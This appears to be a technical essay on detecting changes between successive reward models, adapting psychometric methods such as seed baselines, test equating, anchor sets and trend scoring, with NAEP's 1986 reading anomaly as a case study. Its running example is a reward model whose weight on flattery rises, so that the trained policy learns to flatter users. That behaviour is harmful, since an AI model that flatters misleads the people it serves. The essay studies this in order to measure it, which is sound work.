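A developer who tests 40 features at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms even if nothing has changed. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) faced this problem in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, when they tested whether translation made individual benchmark questions harder or easier. They set their threshold so that about 5% of the questions they flagged would be false alarms. Before testing, they put the languages on a common scale using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least, and they then tested each remaining question. These reference questions play a similar part to the weight on quality in the flattery example, which the developer uses to judge the other weights. However, Dhar and colleagues chose their reference questions from the same data they were testing, so they would have missed a shift shared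 by those questions.

They also found that a question's difficulty was more stable across languages than its discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On a mathematics benchmark, agreement between languages on how the questions ranked was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, where 1 means identical rankings. Discrimination corresponds to a loading, so testing only for shifts in average scores could miss changes in the less stable property.

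The developer may also not have thought of the feature that matters. The residuals, the parts of the scores that the regression doesn't explain, can help to find it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* measured how far the marks for each summary lay from those its Rasch model predicted. Expert raters and the larger language-model judges broadly agreed about which summaries were good (their estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.69), but not about which were difficult to mark (the sizes of their residuals had a correlation of only 0.09). For successive reward models, the developer can read the responses whose scores rose or fell most after accounting for the rated features, and look for something they have in common.

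### Editing one feature at a time

Editing responses is a more direct way to separate flattery from features that accompany it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to exaggerate one feature of a response, such as length, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user, and then to rewrite the exaggerated version without that feature. They compared the two rewritten versions so that both would contain any side effects of rewriting. They did this for 100 prompts per feature and asked three people to judge each pair.

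Across all the features, reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For flattery, people favoured the more agreeable version about 50% of the time and reward models did so about as often, but language-model judges favoured it about 75% to 85% of the time. The weight on flattery could therefore rise sharply if a developer replaced a reward model with such a judge between rounds.

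The developer would score the same edited pairs with both reward models. For each pair, subtracting the plain version's score from the flattering version's gives the effect of flattery and cancels the prompt's constant. The average change in this effect from one model to the other estimates the change in v without a statistical adjustment for length or quality, though the two models' scores still need to be in comparable units.

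Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version lost. The rate at which the models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between models and people in how often they favoured the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench didn't fall. How much a reward model depends on particular features can therefore change considerably while its accuracy stays about the same.

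Mathematics problems let testers hold quality fixed without human ratings. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a correct answer of about 170 words, a wordier correct answer of about 480 words and an incorrect answer. A model with no length bias should prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. An older model did better when the correct answer was wordy, and several newer ones did worse, perhaps because their developers had selected training data to discourage wordiness. The size and direction of the bias also varied with the base network, so a new base network can change what a reward model rewards even if the preference data stay the same.

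Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by removing a single direction from the network's internal representation, but the same method didn't work well for flattery. The effect of flattery may therefore depend on context, and a single weight could hide a large effect on some prompts and none on others. The developer should at least estimate the effect separately for different kinds of prompt, such as factual questions and requests for an opinion.

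The developer should also make edits that ought to change the score, such as inserting a factual error, because a reward model that gave every text the same score would show no effect of flattery. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that a judge's stability under irrelevant edits places no limit on its sensitivity to relevant ones, so the developer has to measure both.

### Why ordinary significance tests mislead

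A developer can easily score hundreds of thousands of responses, and with that much data almost any difference between two reward models is statistically significant. The regression's standard error measures how much the result would vary with a different sample of responses, but not how much it would vary if the developer trained the reward models again. Each round usually produces only one reward model, and the developer can't estimate the variation from retraining with a single pair of models.

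The table below is based on two assumptions: the standard error from sampling N independent responses is 1/√N, and the weight on flattery has a standard deviation of 0.03 across models trained on the same data with different random seeds. A seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. The difference in this weight between two independently trained models then has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042.

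| Responses | Standard error from sampling responses | A change of 0.02, in those standard errors | The same change, allowing for seeds too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 6.3 | 0.5 |

A change of 0.02 is about half the typical difference between two models trained on identical data, so it is weak evidence that the new round of data altered the reward model, even if a test on 100,000 responses finds it highly significant. Scoring more responses reduces the sampling error but not the variation between training runs.

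*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows the same problem in evaluations that use language-model judges. Three judges classified 141 AI responses as safe or unsafe under five versions of the instructions and three temperature settings, with eight repetitions, giving 50,760 judgements in total. Messing estimated that the largest share of the variance, 43.9%, came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, while less than 5% came from the wording of the instructions.

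Ordinary confidence intervals omit most of these sources. At a nominal 95% level, they contained the true value 80% of the time in the safety evaluation and 49% of the time in a task about political ideology. Intervals that included the other sources contained it 93% of the time in both. In Messing's simulations, the ordinary intervals became less reliable as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that still contained the judge's error.

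Messing also uses the variance estimates to plan better evaluations. In the safety evaluation, doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the estimate by 38.7%, and using one judge instead of three would increase it by 106%. For two rounds of reward models, the corresponding formula is

variance of the estimated change = 2s²/K + t²/N

where s is the standard deviation between seeds, K is the number of reward models trained in each round, and t²/N is the variance from sampling N responses. With s at 0.03 and t at 1, going from 10,000 responses to 100,000 reduces the standard error only from 0.044 to 0.043. Training five models per round and keeping 10,000 responses reduces it to 0.021.

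### Retrained models as the baseline

To get a baseline, the developer retrains the first-round reward model several times on the same data with different seeds, runs the same regression on each copy and measures how much the weight on flattery varies. If the standard deviation is 0.03, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.042 (0.03 × √2). The change from 0.05 to 0.25 is about 4.7 of these standard deviations, so chance in training is an unlikely explanation. A change of 0.05 would be only 1.2 standard deviations, which chance could plausibly explain.

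The estimate of the spread is rougher with fewer copies, so the threshold should be higher. If the weights are normally distributed and the copies are separate from the two models being compared, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 4.3 standard deviations with three copies, 2.8 with five and 2.3 with ten. The flattery result exceeds the threshold in each case, but only narrowly with three copies.

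A change can matter even if it is within the usual variation between seeds. If the new reward model gives flattery more weight, the policy will learn to flatter whether the cause was the new data or the seed. The baseline helps the developer choose a fix. If chance is a plausible cause, retraining with another seed or averaging several models may solve the problem, but if the data are the cause, retraining on them will probably reproduce it.

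Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how seeds affect reward models. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they pretrained five base networks that differed only in their seeds and fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models. On held-out data like the training data, the models' accuracies were nearly identical, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different base networks each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time in the summarisation and helpfulness tasks. Their rankings diverged further as a policy was trained against one of them, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak.

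For the baseline, a developer needs to measure the spread among copies on both the old policy's responses and the new policy's, because copies that agree on the old responses may disagree on the new ones. Reward models that shared a base network also agreed more than those that didn't, so if the second round uses a new base network, retraining only the output layer or repeating the fine-tuning will underestimate the variation to expect.

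Later work confirms that these differences are more than an arbitrary constant added to every score. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten output layers on one frozen base network with the same data and found that constant offsets couldn't explain how much their scores differed. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, varied the training settings instead of only the seed. Two of their models had almost the same test accuracy, 74.95% and 74.69%, but scored 0.121 and 0.080 on a measure of how near the top each model ranked the best response.

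A developer can't safely assume that the spread between training runs will be the same size as in someone else's experiment. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained policies with three seeds each and found typical standard deviations from 0.012 to 0.076 on the same agreement score, depending on the language model and training method. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that the usual error bar reflects. It likens retraining with an unchanged recipe to checking a ruler's precision by measuring the same object twice.

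Changing only the seed also leaves out the chance variation that comes from sampling the data. A second round collects new comparisons, and even with the same annotators, instructions and policy, a fresh sample would produce a slightly different reward model. To include this variation, the developer can train each copy on a random resample of the first round's prompts and their comparisons. If sampling the data adds a standard deviation of 0.04 to the 0.03 from seeds, the total is 0.05, and the change of 0.20 falls from 4.7 standard deviations to 2.8. That is still noteworthy, but it is much weaker evidence than the result from varying only the seed.

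The same baseline can replace the conventional limits for factor models. The developer runs the invariance steps on pairs of models trained on the same data and records how much the CFI falls each time. If the CFI typically falls by 0.015, a fall of 0.012 between rounds is no evidence of construct drift, even though it exceeds the usual limit of 0.01.

Agreement among retrained copies doesn't show that any of them is right. Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that all their reward models shared, such as high scores for wordy replies that didn't answer the question. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why, as the number of reward models grows, their average converges on the correct reward only if their errors cancel out, and otherwise on the shared mistake. If every second-round copy gives flattery a weight of about 0.25, the developer can be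 confident that the seed didn't cause it, but still has to find out whether annotators wanted flattery, the new comparisons happened to favour it, or the base network made it easy to learn.

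## Can scores from successive reward models be put on one scale?

Converting a new reward model's scores to the old model's scale takes only two means and two standard deviations, but the converted scores can replace the old ones only if both models measure the same construct about equally well. Testing bodies face this problem whenever they write a new version, or form, of an exam. They build every form to the same specification, but one usually turns out harder than another, so 60 marks on one may represent the same ability as 63 on the other. Equating corrects for this difference so that the two sets of scores are interchangeable. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) dates the two standard equating methods to the early 1920s. A retrained reward model is like a new form, and the responses it scores are like the examinees.

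### Which responses does each model score?

To equate two forms of a test, a testing body has to separate the difficulty of the forms from the ability of the people who took them. Three designs do this.

| Design | In an exam | With reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Single group | The same people take both forms | Both models score the same responses |
| Random groups | Each person takes one form, chosen at random | Each model scores a random half of the responses |
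| Anchor test | Two different groups take one form each, and both answer a set of shared questions | Each model scores different responses, and a third instrument scores all of them |

The single-group design needs the fewest people, but exam boards often can't use it because people get tired or learn from the first form. Some boards have half the group take the forms in reverse order to estimate these effects. Neither problem arises with reward models, since scoring a stored response with one model doesn't change the other model's score.

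The single-group design can be much more precise. If both models' scores have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, the estimated difference between their means has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N when both score the same N responses (the single-group design) and 2σ²/N when each scores its own random set of N responses (the random-groups design). With a correlation of 0.9, the random-groups design needs ten times as many responses per model for the same precision. Scoring a response takes very little compute, so a developer who still has the old model should use the single-group design.

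The anchor-test design is for developers who no longer have the old model, perhaps because a provider has withdrawn the language model that served as the judge. Suppose the old model scored only first-round responses, the new model scored only second-round responses, and a third judge, which hasn't changed, scored both sets. The developer can convert a new score of 3.0 in two steps:

| Responses | Reward model's mean (SD) | Third judge's mean (SD) | Conversion |
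|---|---|---|---|
| Second round | New model: 2.0 (2.0) | 6.0 (1.0) | New score of 3.0 → judge's score of 6.5 |
| First round | Old model: 0.4 (1.6) | 5.0 (1.0) | Judge's score of 6.5 → old score of 2.8 |

The second step assumes that the relation between the judge and the old model is the same for second-round responses as for first-round ones. That assumption can't be tested with these data because the old model never scored any second-round responses. Storing every reward model is an easy way to avoid the problem.

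### Mean, linear and equipercentile conversion

Suppose both models score the same large set of responses, half from chat and half from coding tasks. The developer subtracts from each score the same model's score for a fixed reference response to that prompt, because preference data don't determine the overall level of a prompt's scores. The old model's scores then have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.60, and the new model's have a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 2.33.

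Mean equating assumes that the two scales differ only by a constant. The new scores are 1.7 higher on average, so a new score of 4.5 becomes 2.8. Linear equating also matches the standard deviations:

old = μ_old + (σ_old / σ_new)(new − μ_new)

This gives 0.4 + (1.60/2.33) × 2.4, or about 2.05. Linear equating is usually better for reward models, because retraining can easily change the unit of reward.

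Equipercentile equating matches the whole distribution. If 85% of responses score below 4.5 on the new model and 85% score below 2.2 on the old one, 4.5 converts to 2.2. The method gives the same result as linear equating when the two distributions have the same shape, but is useful when the shapes differ, for example if the new model gives nearly all good responses similar high scores.

Equipercentile equating is weak at the extremes, because only ten of 1,000 responses in the comparison set lie above the 99th percentile. Training pushes the policy towards high scores, so its responses may soon score above everything in the set. The equipercentile method then has no data for those scores, and the linear method has to extrapolate.

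### Linking item response parameters

When developers use an item response model, they link its parameters instead of the scores. Its scale is arbitrary too. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by A, adding B to each and dividing every slope by A leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Separate analyses therefore usually produce different scales, and developers need shared items to find A and B.

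Suppose three shared items have difficulties of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 in the new analysis and −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4 in the old one. Multiplying the new difficulties by A = 2 and adding B = 0.4 gives the old ones exactly, and dividing a new slope of 1.6 by A gives 0.8 on the old scale. Real estimates rarely match exactly, so the method that Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord published in 1983 compares expected total scores on the shared items. It computes these scores at a range of abilities, once from the old parameters and once from the converted new ones, and finds the A and B that bring the two curves closest together. An error in one item's slope therefore affects the choice of A and B only to the extent that it changes the expected total score.

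If the reward models have all scored the same responses, a developer can often skip this step by fitting one item response model to all the scores, in which each response has a single quality value.

### When does a conversion count as equating?

In *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, Dorans and Holland (2000) work from five requirements that a conversion must meet to count as equating.

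| Requirement | Meaning for an exam | Meaning for two reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both forms test the same ability | Both models reward the same qualities |
| Equal reliability | Both forms are equally precise | Both models' scores contain the same share of error |
| Symmetry | Converting a score and converting it back returns the original | The same |
| Equity | No candidate has a reason to prefer either form | A response has the same chance of passing a cut-off under both models |
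| Population invariance | One conversion holds for every group of candidates | One conversion holds for every kind of response |

Moses adds that testing bodies should give both forms under the same conditions, and that the forms' reliability should be high as well as equal. No pair of exams perfectly meets all these requirements, and Moses treats them as aims.

Equating requires the two sets of scores to be equally reliable, but developers often retrain reward models to make them more accurate. Suppose two models measure exactly the same quality, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across responses. The standard deviation of the errors is 1 for the old model and 0.5 for the new one. Linear equating multiplies the new scores by 1.26 to match the spread of the old ones. If the errors are normally distributed and the cut-off is 2.0 on the old scale, the chance of passing is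 as follows.

| True quality of the response | Old model | New model after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |

The converted scores have the same mean and standard deviation as the old ones, but the new model rejects more mediocre responses and accepts more good ones, which is an improvement but violates equity.

Psychometricians disagree about how much reliability matters. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* calls equal reliability more of a convenience than a requirement. According to *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited*, Lord argued in 1980 that equating is possible only if two forms are perfectly reliable or strictly parallel. The article relaxes the problem slightly and concludes instead that any two forms measuring the same ability can be equated. One related proposal uses a different conversion at each level of ability. Moses objects that this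 probably breaks other requirements, including consistent scoring rules. If a developer used these conversions with one cut-off, the same reward would pass for some responses and fail for others.

A conversion that doesn't meet the requirements is a weaker form of linking. It may still align two scales well enough to compare averages for the kinds of responses used to build it. Another weaker form is prediction, which multiplies the slope of the linear formula by the correlation between the two models:

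predicted old = μ_old + ρ(σ_old / σ_new)(new − μ_new)

If the correlation is 0.8, a new score of 4.5 predicts an old score of 1.72, but an old score of 1.72 predicts a new score of 3.64, so prediction isn't symmetric. Prediction is the right way to estimate what the old model would have given a particular response. However, predicted scores vary less than real ones, so fewer of them would pass a high cut-off.

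### Chat and code need different conversions

The pooled figures in the earlier example hide a difference between the two kinds of response.

| Responses | Old mean (SD) | New mean (SD) | Old-scale value of a new score of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.8 (1.6) | 3.3 (2.0) | 1.76 |
| Code | 0.0 (1.5) | 0.9 (2.0) | 2.70 |
| Pooled | 0.4 (1.60) | 2.1 (2.33) | 2.05 |

A score of 4.5 on the new scale converts to an old-scale score 0.94 points higher for code responses than for chat responses. The pooled conversion is wrong for both, and it depends on the proportion of code and chat responses. If 80% of the responses had come from chat, it would have converted 4.5 to 1.86.

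Suppose the developer used to keep responses that scored at least 2.0 on the old model. Under the pooled conversion, the equivalent cut-off on the new model is 4.43. If scores within each group are normally distributed, the share of chat responses that pass rises from 23% to 29%, while the share of code responses that pass falls from 9% to 4%. Code falls from 29% to 12% of the responses kept. The total share kept hardly changes, so the developer might not notice the shift.

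This check also tests for construct drift. If two models measure the same construct with equal reliability, each score on one corresponds to one score on the other, and that match is the same for every kind of response. If the new model has started to reward something more common in chat than in code, such as a friendly tone, it will score chat responses higher than code responses that the old model rated equally.

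The new model scores code responses higher relative to the fixed reference responses than the old model did, and chat responses have gained even more. A change of unit, even a different one for each kind of response, can't explain this. It would only multiply each mean, and no multiplication turns the mean of 0.0 for code into 0.9.

The check can fail without any drift if the two models aren't equally reliable. In the example where the old model's errors were twice as large, suppose one group of responses has an average quality of 0 and another an average of 1, with the same spread. The two groups' linear conversions differ by 0.26 points, although both models measure only quality. The developer should compare the models' reliability before attributing a small difference to drift.

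Dorans and Holland introduced two measures of how far the groups' conversions differ, both based on root-mean-square differences. At a new score of 4.5, the chat conversion is 0.29 below the pooled one and the code conversion is 0.65 above it. The root mean square of these differences is 0.50, or 0.31 standard deviations of the old scores. Some difference is normal, and *Measuring Subpopulation Invariance in Test Equating with Equivalence Testing* says the difficulty is deciding when a small difference matters. For reward models, copies retrained with different seeds can again serve as the baseline.

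The result also depends on which groups are compared. If the retrained model began rewarding length, a comparison of chat and code responses would miss the change if both groups had the same average length and spread. The developer should also compare long responses with short ones, flattering ones with plain ones, and the old policy's responses with the new policy's.

A linear conversion between two models' scores is not by itself evidence that they measure the same construct, because the formula can put any set of numbers on the scale of any other. For example, if the responses average 200 words with a standard deviation of 80, a 320-word response is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the formula converts its length to the reward 1.5 standard deviations above the mean reward, here 2.8. In the single-group design, both models score the same responses, so we can also calculate the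 correlation between their scores, which the formula ignores. If the correlation is low, the converted scores are poor predictions of the other model's scores for individual responses. The correlation can be high even when the new model rewards a feature that the old one didn't, if that feature is rare in the sample.

### Keeping an anchor set usable

Exam boards can rarely test the same people every year, so they repeat some of the questions. A developer can instead reuse the equivalent of the test-takers by having every reward model score the same fixed set of prompts and responses, though this anchor set has to be maintained.

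The anchor set's coverage determines which responses the conversion applies to. With only chat responses in the anchor set, a code response's score of 4.5 would convert to 1.76 instead of 2.70. In *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, Mazzeo and von Davier advise that PISA, which compares the skills of 15-year-olds across countries, should measure trends with many questions that together represent the whole subject. They consider a trend stable if different sets of suitable questions give roughly the same result. A developer can apply this standard by splitting the anchor set into two halves with the same mix of tasks and comparing the conversions they produce.

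The anchor set also needs some responses from each new policy. If the developer has kept the earlier reward models, each of them can score these responses too. The developer can then convert scores one round at a time or directly to the first round's scale. Over six rounds, the first method takes five conversions, and independent errors of 0.05 in each combine to an error of about 0.11. Direct conversion avoids this accumulation but relies on the first model's scores for responses very unlike its training data.

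Leakage occurs when anchor responses enter a reward model's training data. Suppose the new model's chat scores should have a standard deviation of 2.0, but training on the anchor pairs has raised the standard deviation of the anchor responses' scores to 2.5. If the old model's standard deviation is 1.6, the slope of the conversion falls from 1.6/2.0 = 0.80 to 1.6/2.5 = 0.64. A fresh response that scores 2 points above the new model's mean converts to 1.28 points above the old mean instead of 1.60. The developer can reduce this risk by excluding anchor prompts and close variants of them from all training data, and can check whether the main anchor set has leaked by occasionally using a second one.

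An anchor's meaning can also change while its text stays the same. Psychometricians call this item parameter drift, in which a question becomes easier or harder for people of the same ability. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a question about acid rain that was used in four US science assessments between 1978 and 1988. It became easier over time, presumably because the news covered acid rain more, not because pupils had become better at science. An anchor response that names a country's prime minister can likewise become wrong after an election, and a retrained reward model should then give it a lower score.

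To find anchors that have shifted, the developer can fit a conversion from the old scale to the new one and look for responses whose new scores are far from the converted values. Outdated answers should be removed from the anchor set. But if the scores of several flattering responses have risen together, removing those responses would hide the drift the developer is looking for. The size of the shift doesn't show which has happened, so someone has to read the responses.

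Even in a large testing programme, it can be unclear why a result changes with the method used to link assessments. The OECD links PISA assessments through common questions whose parameters it holds constant across countries and years. Government of the Netherlands (2022) reports that the Dutch reading result for 2018 was higher when analysts estimated the trend with a country-specific procedure. The analysts couldn't tell whether the common questions worked differently for Dutch pupils or a new test design had affected the results.

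### The reading scores that fell too far

The best-known failure of this kind happened in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of US pupils. In 1986 it tested about 100,000 pupils aged 9, 13 and 17 in reading and other subjects. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes a substantial fall in reading scores between 1984 and 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds, and a slight rise among 13-year-olds. The 17-year-olds appeared to have lost about two years' worth of progress.

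Rothman (1988) reports in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that NAEP's director found the results unbelievable. Other reading tests showed no similar fall. Investigators considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, on a day of testing, had upset the pupils. Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but couldn't estimate from the existing data how much the changes in the test had contributed to the fall.

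A 15-member panel also blamed the test's design and administration. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and had answered more background questions. The gap between strong and weak pupils had also widened, which an analysis of averages alone had missed. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued instead that the fall in scores was real, partly because schools had moved away from teaching phonics. The others replied that curricula don't change that quickly.

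To settle the matter, NAEP ran a bridge study in 1988, giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of pupils. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and recovered by 1988. Most of the apparent fall probably arose because the 1986 test placed the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) likewise attributes it partly to changes in the order and context of the questions. The researchers advised against changing a test while using it to measure change. They still didn't fully understand the results, and NAEP never reported the 1986 scores as part of the trend.

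According to Kolen, NAEP then split into a main assessment that could follow changes in teaching and a trend assessment that kept the same booklets and procedures. Developers could similarly update the reward model they train with and keep a fixed instrument for tracking progress, though the fixed instrument would become less reliable as the policy's outputs changed.

The wording of NAEP's repeated questions had not changed, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. For a reward model, the context of an anchor response includes the system prompt, the formatting of the conversation and the length at which the software cuts off responses. For a language-model judge, it also includes the instructions and any other responses in the same call. Mazzeo and von Davier write that NAEP now assumes that every change could matter unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

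A bridge study for reward models takes little compute. If a developer has changed both the model and the formatting, each model can score the anchor set in both formats. Suppose the old model's average score is 0.4 in the old format and 1.0 in the new one, and the new model's average in the new format is 2.1. The average has then risen by 1.7, of which 0.6 comes from switching the old model to the new format and 1.1 comes from replacing the old model while keeping the new format. The developer should check these figures separately for chat and code, since Mazzeo and von Davier warn that an average adjustment fails if the effect varies between groups.

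### Calibrating reward models to human votes

A related practice adjusts a reward model to match human votes instead of an earlier model. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found that reward models overrate some policies. They compared average rewards on 805 prompts with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The site summarises the votes as Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts a difference in rating into an expected win rate:

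P(O beats R) = 1 / [1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)]

CHARM takes an overrated policy O and a reference policy R, and finds the constant to subtract from O's scores so that O's average predicted win rate against R matches the one implied by their Elo ratings. For example, a 40-point Elo lead implies a win rate of 56%. If the reward model scores O 2.2 higher than R on every prompt, it predicts that O wins 90% of the time. Subtracting about 1.97 from all of O's scores lowers this to 56%. CHARM then uses the corrected scores to decide which response wins each pair, and trains the reward model further on those pairs.

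Zhu and colleagues tested the method on five reward models. The Skywork model, which had the largest mismatch, improved from 69.9 to 71.5 on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models score the better response higher despite differences in style. It scored 70.0 when trained on the same pairs without the correction. The score of the model with the smallest mismatch fell slightly, from 66.3 to 66.0.

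The mismatch also varied with the type of prompt. It was 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning and 0.89 for factual questions, where 0 is perfect agreement with the expected win rate. Skywork scored 72.3 with a separate constant for each type and 71.4 with a single constant. As with chat and code, one conversion doesn't suit every kind of response.

CHARM changes the reward model to agree better with people, whereas equating keeps the old model's scale, including its mistakes. Equating also applies one rule to every score, but CHARM's constant depends on which policy wrote the response, so identical responses from different policies would get different corrected scores. CHARM's further training produces a new reward model, whose scores need their own conversion.

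A developer could give the rounds a common reference point by calibrating each round's reward model to the same human votes. But Elo ratings exist only for policies whose responses people have voted on, so most unreleased versions have none. Each rating also covers a whole policy, so it doesn't show which features of the responses people liked. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in the winning responses as in the losing ones. Afterwards they appeared 0.61 times as often, although the Elo ratings contain no direct evidence that people dislike emojis.

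## How can a change in the reward model be told from a change in the annotators or their instructions?

Even a reward model that fits its labels perfectly will change when the labels do. If second-round annotators choose flattering replies more often than first-round annotators did, the new reward model should give flattery more weight. The developer can't find the cause by retraining copies on the same labels, and so needs new judgements of old responses.

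### Trend scoring

Testing bodies collect such judgements routinely. When they reuse a question that pupils answer in their own words, they have current scorers mark a sample of answers from the earlier test, and they compare the new marks with the original ones. This method, called trend scoring, isolates changes in marking. NAEP's software shows current scorers a pool of answers from a previous assessment. NAEP's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers a case in which scorers in 2020 marked answers that nine-year-olds had written in a 2012 reading test.

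TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, requires the scoring guide for a reused question to stay the same from one cycle to the next. It also checks whether scorers apply the guide consistently within countries, across countries and over time (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024, *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS*). Agreement is usually high. For fourth-grade mathematics in 2015, TIMSS's *Trend Scoring Reliability for the Constructed Response Items* gives average agreement of 99% in Australia and 98% in Bahrain, although the lowest figure for a single question in Bahrain was 82%.

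The level of disagreement that should cause concern depends on how much scorers normally disagree. NAEP expects nearly 100% agreement on a simple two-point mathematics item but accepts 60% on a complex six-point writing item. It therefore compares agreement across years with the agreement between two scorers in the earlier year. The two rates should be within 8% of each other for two- and three-point items and within 10% for four- to six-point items. Preference labels need a similar baseline, such as how often people repeat their own choices, which was 68% for ten people after three days.

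### Why it matters which responses annotators see again

Trend scoring can produce a false alarm if the tester selects responses by their first score. Suppose annotators pass 90% of responses and fail the rest. Marking is noisy, so a second annotator with the same standard passes 95% of the responses that passed and 45% of those that failed. The table shows the results when second-round annotators with the same standard mark 200 of these responses.

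| | Sample in proportion to first marks | Equal numbers of passes and fails |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at first | 180, of which 9 now fail | 100, of which 5 now fail |
| Failed at first | 20, of which 9 now pass | 100, of which 45 now pass |
| Pass rate, first and second marking | 90% and 90% | 50% and 70% |

Annotators appear to have become much more lenient in the second sample because it contains five times as many failed responses as a proportional sample would, and many of those were good responses that had failed by chance the first time. A paired t-test, which tests whether the average difference between the two marks is zero, would give t = 6.2 and wrongly indicate a change.

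Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, studied this problem at ETS, a large US testing organisation. They simulated 1,000 data sets for each of 78,750 combinations of conditions, with 50 to 1,000 responses and items with two to five score levels. They kept the quality of each response fixed and varied how severe the scoring was and how sharply it separated good responses from bad ones. The paired test kept false alarms under control when the sample matched the original distribution of scores. It produced far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers from each score level, and it also did poorly with a half-and-half mixture of the two designs. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) uses a similar mixture, partly so that scorers see enough examples of rare scores to diagnose mistakes.

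Their alternative, conditional analysis, treats each original score separately. For responses that first received a fail, it compares the new marks with the marks that a second scorer gave to failed responses in the first round. If the second scorer passed 45% of them, a new pass rate of 45% shows no sign of drift, while 65% suggests that the scoring has probably become more lenient. A summary statistic then combines the results across score levels. The six versions that Donoghue and Sgammato tested raised false alarms in about 1% to 2% of data sets on average, below the usual 5%, however they selected the responses. Averaged over all conditions, the versions detected real changes 75% to 79% of the time. Detection was nearly perfect for large changes in severity but poor when only the sharpness of the scoring had changed. A developer who relied on this analysis could therefore miss annotators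 who had become careless without becoming stricter or more lenient.

Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same issues arise when one automated scoring engine replaces another, even an improved version of the first. Successive reward models fit this description. Suppose a developer has archived only responses that scored highly, averaging 2.0 standard deviations above the mean on the old model. If the new model has the same mean and spread and a correlation of 0.8 with the old one, those responses will average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean on the new model, which will look harsher although it isn't. Reweighting the sample only partly fixes this. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) found that reweighting gives the statistics the right expected value but doesn't guarantee that ordinary significance tests work.

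Conditional analysis requires a second score from the first round, which could come from a copy of the reward model trained on the same data with a different seed. If the archived responses also average 1.6 on the copy, selection caused the drop.

### Crossing responses, instructions and annotators

Trend scoring can show that judgements have changed, but not why. Between rounds, a developer may have hired new annotators, rewritten the instructions and collected responses from a new policy, all at once. A crossed design separates these causes by collecting judgements for every combination of old and new annotators, instructions and responses. It requires some annotators who worked in both rounds.

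In the invented example below, each pair contains a flattering reply and a plain one of equal quality. The flattering reply has four more units of flattery. With the earlier weights of 0.05 and 0.25, the old reward model predicts that 55% of annotators will choose the flattering reply, and the new one predicts 73%. In the first round, annotators did choose it 55% of the time. The developer now collects fresh judgements:

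| Pairs | Instructions | Returning annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 57% | 60% |
| Old | New | 65% | 68% |
| New | Old | 58% | 61% |
| New | New | 66% | 69% |

In the rows for old pairs, the new instructions add 8 percentage points. New annotators add 3 points compared with returning ones, and new pairs add 1. Returning annotators also shifted by 2 points, from choosing the flattering reply 55% of the time in the first round to 57% when they judged the old pairs again under the old instructions. Together, these effects account for the rise from 55% to 69%. The new reward model predicts 73%, so the remaining 4 points come from the model or its training data, not from how annotators now judge such pairs. For example, its training pairs may have contained flattering replies that were also better in some way the developer hadn't measured.

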